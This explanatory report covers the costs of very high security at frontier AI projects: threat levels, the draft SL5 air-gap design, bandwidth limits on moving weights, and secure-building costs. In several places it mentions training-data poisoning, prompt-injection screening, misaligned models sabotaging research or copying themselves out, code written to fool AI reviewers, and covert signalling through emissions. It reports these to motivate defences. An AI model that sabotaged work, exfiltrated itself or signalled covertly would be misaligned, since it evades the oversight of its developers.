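# What extreme security would cost AI projects: air gaps, staff surveillance, recruiting and centralisation

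## What would an AI project be protecting, and from whom?

Security at an AI company means the measures that keep outsiders, and some insiders, from stealing, damaging or shutting down what the company has built. Any large technology firm already takes most of these measures, such as strong passwords, encryption, prompt software updates and some network monitoring. Some security specialists and policy researchers doubt that this will be enough for long. The companies that train the most capable AI models ("frontier" models) may soon own something that the world's best intelligence services will assign their best people to steal. To withstand them, a company would have to adopt some of the methods governments use to guard their own secrets: networks cut off from the outside, shielded buildings, research divided so that few people see all of it, and staff who accept background checks and supervision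 of their work. These methods cost money, slow research and exclude some researchers. How many of them a project needs depends on what it holds and who wants it.

### Weights and insights

The assets that matter most are a model's weights and the know-how for building better models.

Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and they are expensive to produce. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief who copies the weights avoids that cost and pays only to run the model, which is cheap by comparison. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture (the structure that exists before training begins), but might be able to work it out from the weights. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force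 (a cross-industry group that plans defences against the most capable states), pointed out in *Security* (2025) that the thief can also remove the safety training.

A frontier model's weights fill terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice and block. Most work with a model also does not require anyone to read the whole file, so a company can keep it on a few guarded servers and have people use it through interfaces that resist copying. But Thiergart said in May 2025 that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops.

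Algorithmic insights are much harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to the earlier report, defines them as new techniques, methods and design know-how that make AI systems materially better. They can be found in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Some run to tens of thousands of lines of code and would be awkward to steal, but others are short enough to say aloud. Participants in RAND's workshop said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. The researchers found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend.

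Algorithmic insights are worth stealing. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. Stolen weights can be used at once, but they are a single model that becomes outdated. A thief needs computers, data and good engineers to use a stolen insight, but can then apply it to every model they train. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival who had obtained the method before its publication could have used it to improve all of their own models, though it would not have given them a finished one.

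A competitor can also copy part of a model's ability without breaking in, by training a different model on its outputs. This is called distillation. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI warned that China-based AI companies were distilling American frontier models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). Securing the weights does not prevent distillation, because the competitor only needs to query the model.

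### Theft, sabotage and loss of access

Most of the literature discusses theft, but an attacker might prefer to damage or disable a project. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft of the task force's proposed rules, aims to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability, the three standard goals of computer security. Theft breaches confidentiality. Sabotage breaches integrity, for example when someone plants corrupted examples in the training data or tampers with the model so that it performs a little worse. Availability fails when the project still has its models but cannot run them, perhaps because an attacker has disabled the computers.

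Thiergart argues that American AI developers would still need protection from sabotage even if Chinese developers have caught up and publish most of their weights, because a rival with equally good models has less to gain from stealing and more to gain from slowing the other side down. She expects that incentive to rise steeply once AI systems do much of the research on their successors, because progress might then be so fast that a project set back by weeks could never recover. This is a forecast, since AI development has not reached that stage. She gives no example of such sabotage, and she says nobody knows how long a setback would have to be to be unrecoverable.

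RAND's two reports leave most of this aside and concentrate on theft and leakage, so a company rated highly on RAND's scale could still be open to sabotage. At the highest level of protection for insights, the rules deliberately give availability lower priority, allowing no exceptions when systems are down.

### The attackers and the levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* introduced the scale that almost everyone in this field now uses. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including national security officials, information security staff at frontier companies and specialists in insider threats. It sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC) by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each class has a matching security level (SL), which describes a system able to stop attacks in that class. The 2026 report reuses the classes and adds a parallel set of insight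 security levels (ISL).

| Class | Typical attackers | Size of one operation | Levels meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted attacks | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1, ISL1 |
| OC2 | Individual professional hackers | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2, ISL2 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | SL3, ISL3 |
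| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups, many foreign intelligence agencies | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million | SL4, ISL4 |
| OC5 | The most capable states, on their highest priorities | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5, ISL5 |

RAND puts insiders in the third row with the syndicates because defending against either takes a comparable investment, although a disgruntled researcher has far less than a million dollars to spend and already has a badge and a password. The fifth class has ten times the people and a hundred times the money of the fourth. RAND's wording is also more cautious at the top level. A system at SL4 "can likely thwart" most operations of its class, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to" do so.

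The insight levels build on the weight levels, since a company that wants to protect its methods also has to secure the underlying models. A company might still protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thinks spies are mainly after the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways attackers could get a company's insights. The 20 experts they consulted worried most about people: bribery, extortion, seduction, planted job candidates, and employees who talk too much. The experts thought several of the 44 were feasible even for the weakest class of attacker, including those involving exposed passwords or former employees.

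All of this is structured expert judgement. The classes are thresholds on a continuum, and nobody has tested a company at SL5 against a real operation of the top class. The experts disagreed, partly along professional lines. Some from ordinary cybersecurity questioned whether soundproofing and shielding against stray electronic signals were necessary or worth the cost, while most from intelligence backgrounds thought them essential.

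Thiergart and colleagues describe the top attacker in the same terms as RAND, as an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion, with access that a state has built up over decades. Their draft takes its security levels from RAND, so the match doesn't independently confirm RAND's description. They add an account of when a laboratory would need this protection, mainly when it is close to fully automating its own research and its best models might be worth more at work inside the company than on sale to customers. They want American laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to.

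Four measures recur in the plans for level 5. An air gap separates a network from all outside networks, so data crosses only by controlled transfer, usually on a physical device that someone carries. A compartment is a body of information that only a named list of people who need it can access. A secure compartmented facility (officially a sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF) is a room or building built to US government rules for handling the most sensitive intelligence. Vetting means checking a person's background, contacts and finances before they get access and for as long as they keep it. Its best-known form is a government security clearance.

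### Where the laboratories stand

Nobody outside the frontier AI companies can say with much confidence how secure they are. Brundage (2026) argues that outsiders lack reliable ways to check the developers' claims about safety and security, and contrasts this with the scrutiny that consumer products, company accounts and food supply chains receive. In 2025 RAND studied the regimes that enforce security standards in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, looking for lessons that might apply to AI. For now, the evidence on AI companies' security consists of estimates, the companies' own statements and the occasional security incident.

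The estimates cluster around security level 3 (SL3). In May 2025 Thiergart put most frontier laboratories between finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, with perhaps a few advanced ones starting on parts of SL4 and some well below the rest. She called this her own estimate and said that no one states such levels publicly. The more recent essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3, enough to disrupt criminals and insiders but not states. In August 2026 RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) set out 262 controls for reaching SL3, which RAND's researchers think an organisation could put in place within six to 12 months. The publication of such guidance suggests that some developers may still be below that level.

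There is less doubt about level 5. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a description of the task force by its host, the Institute for Security and Technology, says that current best practice at frontier companies does not reach that level and, on the present path, probably will not before AI research is automated. The task force exists to close that gap and so has some interest in stressing it, but its draft acknowledges help from security chiefs at Anthropic and OpenAI, who are well placed to know.

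The companies themselves mostly publish commitments and goals. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, records that every developer whose policy it covers commits to securing its weights as models gain more worrying capabilities. In 2025 Anthropic described a security standard, ASL-3, whose aims include protecting weights from theft. In the May 2026 goals of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic wrote that it may at some point become a target of "the world's best-resourced attackers", and listed experimental projects to prepare for that. An update dated 19 October 2026 added goals for the physical security of datacentres, which matters more to Anthropic as it builds its own, and reported that the company had finished, ahead of schedule, an automated system for attacking its own defences. These documents are useful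 signs of where the companies are heading, but none is an outside finding that a company meets a given level of security.

Incidents are a different kind of evidence, because companies do not choose them. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole private information about its technology, which means insights rather than weights. Thiergart mentions a Google engineer who took more than 500 documents on chip design. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. They had used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the route had been open for several weeks, and Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes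 of learning of it. Anthropic says nobody took any weights. If that is right, the incident doesn't show how well the weights would have withstood an attempt to steal them. It does show that people with modest resources and a little legitimate access got further than the company intended, and SL3 is supposed to stop attackers of that kind.

### Two kinds of centralisation

Proposals to secure AI research often involve bringing it together, either under one command or in one place. Organisational centralisation means merging several AI projects under a single command, and it doesn't require a single site. Thiergart and colleagues allow their protected network to span several datacentres and a remote office in, for example, San Francisco, joined by encrypted links, so a merged project built to their draft could be spread across many sites.

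Physical centralisation is the concentration of computers or staff at one or a few sites, whoever owns them. Several rival companies could occupy buildings on one guarded campus and share the fence, the guards and the power supply while keeping their staff, networks and research separate. Unlike a merger, sharing a campus need not change who gives the orders or who may see the research, but it exposes more equipment to a single break-in or power cut.

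## What does an air gap change in AI research?

Most AI researchers look up error messages online, install free software in seconds, ask a cloud-based assistant to write functions, and download new datasets on the day of release. Behind an air gap, they could do these things only after a delay, or not at all. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues gives the fullest public account of what would replace these habits, so this section follows one experiment through the network it describes.

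Their design is at an early stage. The draft dates from March 2026, and a web copy last updated on 4 June 2026, according to its *About* page, is still version 0.1 with the same *Open Questions*. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare and gives no figure for how long a researcher should wait at any of the steps below. The waiting times and sizes in the examples are therefore illustrations.

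### A network inside a network

The design has an outer and an inner boundary. The outer one is the air gap, which surrounds the whole SL5 network, where the company develops, trains and internally uses its protected models. Traffic between the network's sites passes through at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic.

The inner boundary surrounds a weight enclave, the only place where a system can access the protected weights directly. Training, fine-tuning, running the model and studying its internals all happen there. A company can have more than one enclave, but each must be in a single facility, and no network may connect two of them directly.

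No part of the SL5 network is open to the public, so customers could not use a model running on it. In 2025 Thiergart asked whether a company could still run models at SL5. The draft would allow it to, but only for its own staff and AI systems. Models for customers would have to run elsewhere, under lighter protection.

### Getting the data and the software in

Suppose a researcher hears of a newly released set of mathematics problems. She wants to fine-tune the company's best model on it (train the finished model a little further) to see whether this also makes the model better at physics and, if so, what changes inside the model.

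Researchers cannot work from home, because any computer that can reach protected information must be in a shielded area with no wireless devices, cameras, microphones or video calls, built to rules adapted from those for SCIFs. Thiergart said in 2025 that getting frontier engineers to move to the desert, where the datacentres are, would be extremely hard. The draft therefore allows remote offices, though each needs the same costly construction.

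She can't search the web at her desk. The company can keep online computers in another part of the building, as long as they have no network path to protected information, but walking there and back takes a few minutes each time. She also can't paste an error message from one machine into the other, and she has to be careful that her searches don't reveal what she is working on.

The dataset has to stay in a staging area, physically separate from the internal systems, while software checks it for content designed to attack AI models. It might contain poisoned examples that train a hidden behaviour into a model, or text that causes a model to ignore its instructions. Thiergart and colleagues apply the rule to everything a model might read, including prompts, code, images and configuration files, and suggest stricter thresholds for training data. Data that passes can move inside. If the software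 flags something or the result is inconclusive, a person has to review it first.

How long this takes depends largely on false alarms. If the dataset holds ten million problems and the software wrongly flags one in a thousand, reviewing those 10,000 problems at a minute each would take one person about four weeks. The draft allows a company to review only a sample, and the researcher could also leave the flagged problems behind and start with the rest.

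The wait gives only limited protection, because Thiergart and colleagues concede that even the best available detectors are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. They want companies to fund research on better ones. They also want a record of which detector version checked which data, so that a company can scan the data again after a big improvement. A dataset could then come under suspicion a year after it arrived, when several models have already been trained on it.

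Outside software goes through the same process, because the draft counts code as data that needs screening. Programmers usually install a free package with a single command, which also fetches every other package it depends on. Inside the air gap, each of those packages must already be in the company's screened collection or go through screening first. The company can bring in popular packages in bulk, which covers most requests. It is harder to plan for a small package that only one researcher wants, or for a bug fix released yesterday. A few programs don't work at all without an internet connection, and the documentation for many software libraries is hard to download in searchable form.

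### Running the experiment

Once the data and packages are in, the researcher can work fairly freely as long as she stays outside the weight enclave. Thiergart and colleagues designed this part of the network for quick prototyping. Less sensitive models and code that hasn't been through full human review can run there on confined machines with few privileges. She can try the dataset on a small model, find the bug in her script and run it again about as fast as she does today. She loses her cloud coding assistant, because she can't send her code to another company's servers. Thiergart and colleagues expect AI systems to use this area heavily too, with the protected models writing experiments that run on the confined machines.

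She can also use the best model without entering the enclave. An interface at the boundary passes questions in and answers out, which is enough to test prompts or measure the model's score on a set of physics questions.

Fine-tuning has stricter rules because it needs the weights themselves. Only code the company has already approved can run in the enclave. A researcher's code has to pass tests strict enough to guard against an attacker with a state's resources, then receive a cryptographic signature, which the AI chips check before running the code. Some operations on the weights need approval from two people, at least one of them from the most closely vetted tier of staff, so she may also have to wait for a colleague.

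For a fine-tuning run that takes days, an extra hour or two of testing hardly matters. The draft's ban on interactive coding environments in the enclave would disrupt the second half of her experiment more. People who study a model's internals often work in a notebook, a program in which they run a few lines of code, look at the result and decide what to try next. If each step took an hour to test and sign, ten steps would fill more than a working day. She could plan all ten in advance, but then she couldn't react to what she found. She could also ask for approval of a general tool whose settings she can change without a new signature. It is unclear how flexible such a tool could be before it amounted to a banned interactive environment.

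More checks may be added, because an attacker who controls the computer around the chips might run approved operations in an unapproved order to carry information out. Thiergart and colleagues describe two possible defences. The chip could check the whole sequence against an approved one, or the company could combine operations into larger blocks that it has verified not to leak. Either would probably mean extra work whenever a researcher invents a new type of layer or a new training step, which is a good part of frontier researchers' work. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether these checks are feasible for training, fine-tuning and interpretability (the study of models' internals).

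### Getting the results out

Hardware at the edge of the enclave limits how many bytes can leave each second, regardless of the software on either side. This works because a model's weights are far larger than its answers. If the limit is low enough, a thief who has beaten every other defence still needs weeks or months to move the weights, and must go undetected throughout.

The draft sets no value for the limit, which each company would choose to suit the size of its model and the attackers it expects. For example, a model with two trillion weights, each stored in one byte, fills 2 terabytes (TB). At a limit of 1 megabyte per second (MB/s), a thief using the whole connection would need two million seconds, or about 23 days, to move the weights out of the enclave. If he used only a tenth of the connection to avoid detection, he would need about 230 days. The weights would then still be on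 the outer network, which has its own air gap.

Text gets through easily at the same limit. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token is about 4 bytes, so about 250,000 tokens can cross the boundary each second, enough for 5,000 AI assistants that each write 50 tokens a second.

| Outbound limit | Time for 2 TB of weights to leave | Text tokens per second | Share of a daily 2 TB synchronisation |
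|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 MB/s | 231 days | 25,000 | 0.4% |
| 1 MB/s | 23 days | 250,000 | 4% |
| 10 MB/s | 2.3 days | 2.5 million | 43% |
| 23 MB/s | 1 day | 5.8 million | about 100% |

The fine-tuned model's physics scores amount to a few kilobytes, so the researcher gets them at once. Her study of the model's internals involves far more data. If the model has 100 layers, and each layer produces 10,000 two-byte numbers per token, the internal record of one token is 2 MB and takes two seconds to leave the enclave. A record of a million tokens is as large as the weights and would take the same 23 days, so she has to do the analysis inside, with signed code, and bring out only the findings.

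If a company has automated much of its research, the limit might be too low even for text. Its AI systems would run their experiments in the outer network but get all their instructions from a model in the enclave. Raising the limit tenfold would let ten times as many of them work at once, but it would also cut the time a thief would need from 23 days to a little over two. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to save bandwidth instead. The company could remove the model's written reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave, although anyone checking that reasoning would then have to do so inside. Or the protected model could send out only a plan, which weaker models outside would carry out.

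The draft's argument depends on the model being much larger than the output people need from it, and the draft says a company would need other controls if that stopped being true. This size difference already doesn't protect algorithmic insights, which can leak through a conversation or, as RAND adds, a visible screen. Even a method that takes 50,000 lines of code, at 40 bytes a line, is only 2 MB and would cross the boundary in two seconds.

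That is a reason to cut off the whole research network and not just the weights. Sella Nevo, first author of RAND's report on weights, suggests a more selective approach in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. He would combine throughput limits with vetted interfaces, and use air-gapped access for the most flexible work on highly sensitive material. More researchers could probably keep their ordinary tools under this plan, but more of the company's methods might then be stored on connected machines.

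### Why training has to stay at one site

To train one model in two datacentres, a company gives each of them part of the data and has them regularly exchange updates to the weights, so that both keep working on the same model. Without compression, each exchange contains about one number per weight, so it is roughly as large as the model. Hardware that limits outgoing data only by counting bytes therefore slows these exchanges as much as it slows theft. A limit that makes a thief wait 23 days for the weights also makes the company wait 23 days between exchanges, and loosening it enough for one exchange a day would let the thief take the weights in a day.

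Even one exchange a day would be very few by present standards. In the standard form of this kind of training, the machines exchange updates after every step. If a step takes ten seconds, sending 2 TB each time requires 200 GB per second, 200,000 times the limit in the example.

Researchers have found ways to train with much less communication. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a method called DiLoCo, in which each group of machines trains on its own for perhaps 100 steps before exchanging updates with the others. MIRI is interested in using bandwidth limits to verify how developers use their chips, and treats DiLoCo as a possible way around those limits. A company at SL5 could benefit from DiLoCo too, but in this example exchanging updates every 100 steps would still need 2,000 times the permitted bandwidth.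 The company would have to compress the updates heavily, exchange them far less often, and find out how much worse the resulting model was.

It could also send the data by courier. The draft requires any transfer over the limit to travel on encrypted physical media, and a 2 TB drive fits in a pocket. Thiergart and colleagues mention what they call a speculative arrangement, in which several sites do reinforcement learning and exchange their updates on physical media once a day. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, is plausibly suited to this because much of the computing goes into the trials, which each site can run alone.

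The authors acknowledge that their rule may make training across sites infeasible, and they have not decided whether to keep it. They don't know whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection against the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in a row. If someone can, there is less reason to insist on couriers. Otherwise, the authors want ideas for training across sites without a fast link. They invite evidence on both points, which they say may change the requirements.

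The rule currently restricts training much more than use. A company can deliver copies of the finished model to enclaves in several places and run them there. But its largest training run is limited by the chips and electricity available at one site, and that site becomes an obvious target.

### How much slower would research be?

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much an air gap slows AI research. The team behind the draft SL5 standard still plans to measure this. MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, an undated call for fellows from a research training programme, lists "benchmarking researcher productivity" and air-gap implementation among the areas where the team wants help. The team is also building mock SL5 datacentres in coordination with frontier companies, and these might eventually provide some data.

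There seems to be no usable public figure for how much longer classified software work takes on an air-gapped network than it would online either, though governments have worked this way for decades. Even a good government figure would be hard to apply to AI research, because the loss depends so much on the kind of work. If every experiment had to wait half an hour for approval, a researcher whose experiments take two hours each would get through 80 per cent as many as before, and one whose experiments take ten minutes would get through a quarter as many. The same wait would make almost no difference to a training run of several weeks.

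An air gap would probably most harm short, exploratory work in which each result decides the next step. Thiergart and colleagues seem to have designed their network with this in mind, since they let prototypes run outside the enclave. That will work less well if ideas that succeed on a small model often fail on the best one, because researchers will then need the enclave early and frequently.

### Can the company's own models replace the lost tools?

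AI companies have an advantage over any agency that has worked behind an air gap, because they can run their own frontier models inside it. A good model can write code, explain error messages and answer many of the questions that people now take to a search engine. On this view, researchers lose some convenience but keep most of their speed, and they lose less each year as the models improve.

This is convincing for coding assistance, with some qualifications. The company can install its own assistant inside the enclave, but it can use another firm's there only if that firm agrees to a special installation and the company provides the computers to run it. The same applies to every other online service its engineers depend on. The assistant also uses bandwidth at the edge of the enclave. In the example above, if 2,000 engineers each had one assistant writing 50 tokens a second, the assistants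 would use 40 per cent of the bandwidth limit.

This argument is less convincing for web search. A model has little information about anything published after its training data ends, and it is less reliable on obscure subjects than on well-known ones. The company can bring in copies of reference works and new papers through the staging area and let the model search them, which would meet many daily needs with some delay. But a model can't supply the newly released dataset that this experiment began with. It could write a replacement for a small missing package, though somebody would have to test and maintain it.

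Relying on the company's models also brings a security problem. Thiergart and colleagues count a misaligned or compromised AI model as an insider threat, since it might sabotage research or try to copy itself out. Their first draft contains no measures aimed specifically at this threat, although they expect the defences against states to help. They also warn that attackers may write code designed to fool the AI systems that review code. Having a model do most of the reviewing is the obvious way to shorten the wait for testing and signing, but the company would then depend on that model not being fooled.

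The nearest precedent is still being planned. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top secret networks*, citing Politico, reports that the head of Cyber Command and the NSA has set up a task force to bring commercial models onto the most highly classified American networks and to assess how to do this safely. These agencies have long experience of isolated networks and evidently think that frontier models would be useful on them. The article doesn't cover whether the models make up for the tools that people on those networks lack.

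The reply is stronger if companies wait to switch on SL5 until AI systems do most of the research, which is the main case in the draft. Working in a windowless room doesn't bother AI systems, and they can do other work while waiting for a signature. They would still need new data from outside, and the limit on what can leave the enclave would still constrain them. SL5 would hinder research more at a company that needed it sooner, while people were still doing most of the exploring.

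### Preparing before the gap closes

Some of the disruption comes from having to switch quickly. The draft allows six months for switching on SL5, and the Institute for Security and Technology's version of the target allows three to six, which leaves little time for trial and error. A company that hadn't thought about working without the internet before it decided to switch would have to make its engineers use whatever its security team could put together in time.

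Yonatan Cale argues that much of the preparation can begin now with little effect on anyone's work. In *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a short post for companies' chief information security officers, he suggests doing the slow parts of a project early and leaving out the last step, which is the one that disrupts people's work. He gives the toy example of laying extra network cables in the building but not using them yet.

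He also suggests finding out what people would miss. With the employees' consent, the company could record which websites they use and look for a substitute for each one. Wikipedia is easy to replace because anyone can download it. For social media, the company might buy some employees a separate personal computer and see whether they like it. The record would make the change easier and give the company some evidence of how much its researchers depend on the outside world, but it wouldn't show how long someone would be stuck without each website.

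Cale's remaining suggestion is to use trials to develop security tools that engineers will tolerate. The company could try a more secure way of accessing the weights and, if engineers find it too much trouble, let everyone go back to the old way while the security team works on the next version. After a few rounds, it might have something people are willing to use. He assumes that the security team is short of attention but not money, and so can hand most of these projects to others. Researchers still have to test the bad early versions, but a failed trial disrupts their work little while the old way is still available.

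Trials of this kind could begin in an ordinary office. To test the buildings and hardware, Nevo proposes that the US government fund or run small pilot sites. In an emergency, these sites could also house a model that turned out after training to need the highest protection. The pilots would run models but not pretrain them (pretraining is the first and largest stage of training). They could therefore test the interface, the bandwidth limit and the daily routine of working behind the air gap, but not whether a company can pretrain a frontier model under these rules.

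## What do secure facilities cost in money and time?

Nevo's pilot sites are the first stage of a much more expensive plan. In the same 2025 essay, published by IFP (the Institute for Progress, an American think tank), he estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost "tens of billions" of dollars. The Defense Department or the Department of Energy would lead construction with private companies. The government would own the buildings and public-private partnerships would run them, on the model of the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

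Nevo doubts that anyone will build such a datacentre without government support. A company that spends heavily on security will fall behind rivals that don't, and it suffers only a fraction of the harm from a break-in. For example, if a foreign state plants a hidden flaw to exploit in a future war, the company's peacetime profits are unaffected.

His estimate is very rough. He doesn't say how many facilities the money would buy, how large they would be or whether the figure includes the chips. It also covers whole facilities, including the concrete, power and cooling that an ordinary datacentre needs. A company that was going to build a datacentre anyway would care more about how much extra the secure version costs.

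Even the full amount is small beside what the industry spends. Tom's Hardware put the 2026 investment plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at about $725 billion after the first quarter, and Amazon and Alphabet have since raised theirs. Thirty billion dollars would be about 4 per cent of that total, and $90 billion about 12 per cent. But these four companies build for millions of customers, and only a few AI projects would need SL5. OpenAI and Anthropic, which are not among the four, would have to raise the money or persuade a landlord to spend it.

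### What a company would have to buy

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues describes what a secure facility needs but gives no prices. The walls, floor and ceiling around every area with access to protected information must form one continuous soundproof barrier, normally without windows. Pipes, ducts and cables must pass through this barrier without leaving gaps, and a datacentre has many more of them than an office. Every entrance needs two interlocking doors, with sensors to detect anyone who follows an authorised person in.

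Guards have to respond to an alarm within five minutes if protected material lies in the open, or within 15 if staff have locked it in approved containers. Nobody can lock a running cluster of AI chips in a container, so the five-minute rule would presumably apply. Staffing one guard post around the clock takes about five people, so a site with ten posts would spend $7.5 million a year if each guard costs $150,000. That is very little for a datacentre. Escorts might be a bigger problem. Only staff in the most closely vetted tier may enter the protected areas without an escort, so a technician who comes to replace a pump needs someone from that tier beside him for the whole visit.

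Shielding is necessary because electronic equipment gives off faint signals that a nearby attacker might use to reconstruct data. The draft calls for shielding around the whole protected area and for equipment that stops information leaking out along the power lines. Inside the weight enclave, the computer racks need their own shielded enclosures, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power, across a wide range of frequencies. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced AI model might be able to communicate covertly by varying these emissions.

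Since the company trains and runs its protected models in the enclave, the rule on racks could cover most of its expensive computers. Suppose a cluster has 1,400 racks, each with $3 million of chips, and a shielded enclosure adds $100,000 per rack. The enclosures would cost $140 million, about 3 per cent of the price of the chips. The draft leaves open whether the racks need the full 100 decibels, and experts at the RAND workshop disagreed about whether any shielding is worth the money.

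The chips need new features. Each must prove its identity, encrypt what it sends to other chips, resist physical tampering and block access to its memory, even by the host, the ordinary computer that controls it. Current chips do some of this. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checks rely on a protected part of the host's processor, and commercial chips aren't designed to withstand physical attacks.

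These features add less to the price of each chip when more customers want them. If the extra design work costs $500 million, it adds $500 per chip across a million chips, but $10,000 per chip if a single project buys 50,000. Nevo proposes that the government reduce the cost by funding research on secure hardware and releasing some of its own anti-tamper technology, which it has sometimes refused to share.

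Most of the cost of checking the supply chain is labour. The company would keep an inventory of its suppliers, write security terms into contracts with them and their subcontractors, and investigate firms several steps further up the chain. It would test a sample of AI chips before accepting them and inspect critical hardware with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests, before first use and periodically afterwards. If it can't trust a component, it may have to develop its own. Private companies can use the US government's programme of trusted chip factories only when working on a government contract.

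Companies have to buy some equipment twice. If each link between sites needs two encryption devices at each end, four sites that are all directly linked to each other would need 24 devices. They would also need spares, because a link is cut when one of its devices fails. A separate set of computers for customers would cost far more. Companies can now move chips between research and customers as demand changes. With an air gap, they would have to fix the split in advance and accept that some chips will stand idle. If a tenth of a $10 billion cluster is idle as a result, the company has wasted $1 billion, several times the cost of the shielded racks in the example above.

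### What security adds to the price of a building

The most detailed official prices for secure rooms come from the US Army Corps of Engineers (USACE). Its *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012), a bulletin that expired in 2014, gives planners a quick method. They multiply the cost per square foot of an ordinary office by one factor for extra construction and, separately, by another for security labour, which includes watching the builders. They then add both amounts to the cost of the office.

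The bulletin gives the example of a 7,500-square-foot SCIF inside an army headquarters, with a low to medium threat and no shielding against leaked signals. An ordinary office would cost $252 per square foot. Extra construction adds $202 and security labour adds $227. If the same SCIF needed shielding and faced the highest threat, extra construction would add $379 and security labour $353, for a total of about $984 per square foot at 2012 prices. A more recent trade article, Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction*, puts the average between $350 and $1,000. After more than a decade of inflation, a heavily shielded SCIF would probably cost more than $1,000 per square foot.

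Offices for researchers are still affordable. At $1,500 per square foot, a 50,000-square-foot office for 300 people would cost $75 million, or $250,000 per person, which is probably less than many frontier researchers earn in a year.

No official unit cost seems to be public for a classified datacentre of the size frontier training needs. One way to estimate it roughly is to apply the Corps's method to two ordinary datacentres in Texas, where developers register their building projects with the state. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) for Abilene Building 10 gives an estimated cost of $6.3 billion. The department also lists a building in Midlothian at $880 million. The calculation below uses the Corps's factors for a large, shielded building that faces the highest threat, which together come to 2.7 times the cost of the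 office in its example.

| | Abilene Building 10 | Midlothian, Sharka Building 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered cost estimate | $6.3 billion | $880 million |
| Floor area | 738,382 sq ft | 288,000 sq ft |
| Cost per square foot | about $8,530 | about $3,060 |
| SCIF addition at 2012 prices | $503 million (8%) | $196 million (22%) |
| SCIF addition if prices have doubled | $1.0 billion (16%) | $393 million (45%) |

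The premium is a smaller share at Abilene because the ordinary building costs so much per square foot. The Abilene estimate is for the building's "core & shell", so it presumably excludes the computers. Including them would make the share even smaller.

These figures could be well off. The Corps designed its method for offices, and a shielded hall with very large power and cooling lines is a different kind of building. Multiplying the whole price of the Abilene building by 2.7, instead of the price of an office, would give a premium of $17 billion. This goes against the Corps's instructions, and the result is almost certainly too high, since a transformer doesn't cost more because it serves a shielded room. But it shows how much the premium depends on which parts of a datacentre need special treatment. The calculation also leaves out shielded racks, new chips and supply-chain checks.

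Official estimates are not always reliable either. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the Defense Department's construction cost estimating only partly met good practice on analysing risks, documenting estimates and updating them.

If secure construction and equipment added 10 to 20 per cent to the cost of a $30 billion programme, the extra cost would be $3 billion to $6 billion. Some of the companies involved could pay that out of one year's investment budget.

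### Why time may matter more than money

Companies can't add security features to a finished chip, however much they spend. Designers have to settle these features before tapeout, when the design goes to the factory, and Thiergart and colleagues say the features take years to develop. Much of the money companies are spending in 2026 may therefore go on chips that don't meet the requirements for a weight enclave. A company that switched to SL5 would then have to replace those chips, use them for less sensitive work or accept weaker protection. The draft lists as an open question whether suitable chips will arrive in time.

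From October 2026, the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029 leaves between 15 months and a little over three years. Ordinary datacentres can be built in that time. The schedules in the Texas records are about 14 months from start to completion for the Abilene building and 13 for the one in Midlothian. Developing a new generation of chips in that time is harder, especially if the chipmaker has not yet agreed to the security features.

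Projects also have to plan a building's security before construction starts. Under the Corps's method, observers have to be present for 9 to 25 per cent of the work, depending on the threat, and they can't observe work that has already been done. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), says more generally that including security features from the outset is simpler and cheaper than adding them later, and is sometimes the only option.

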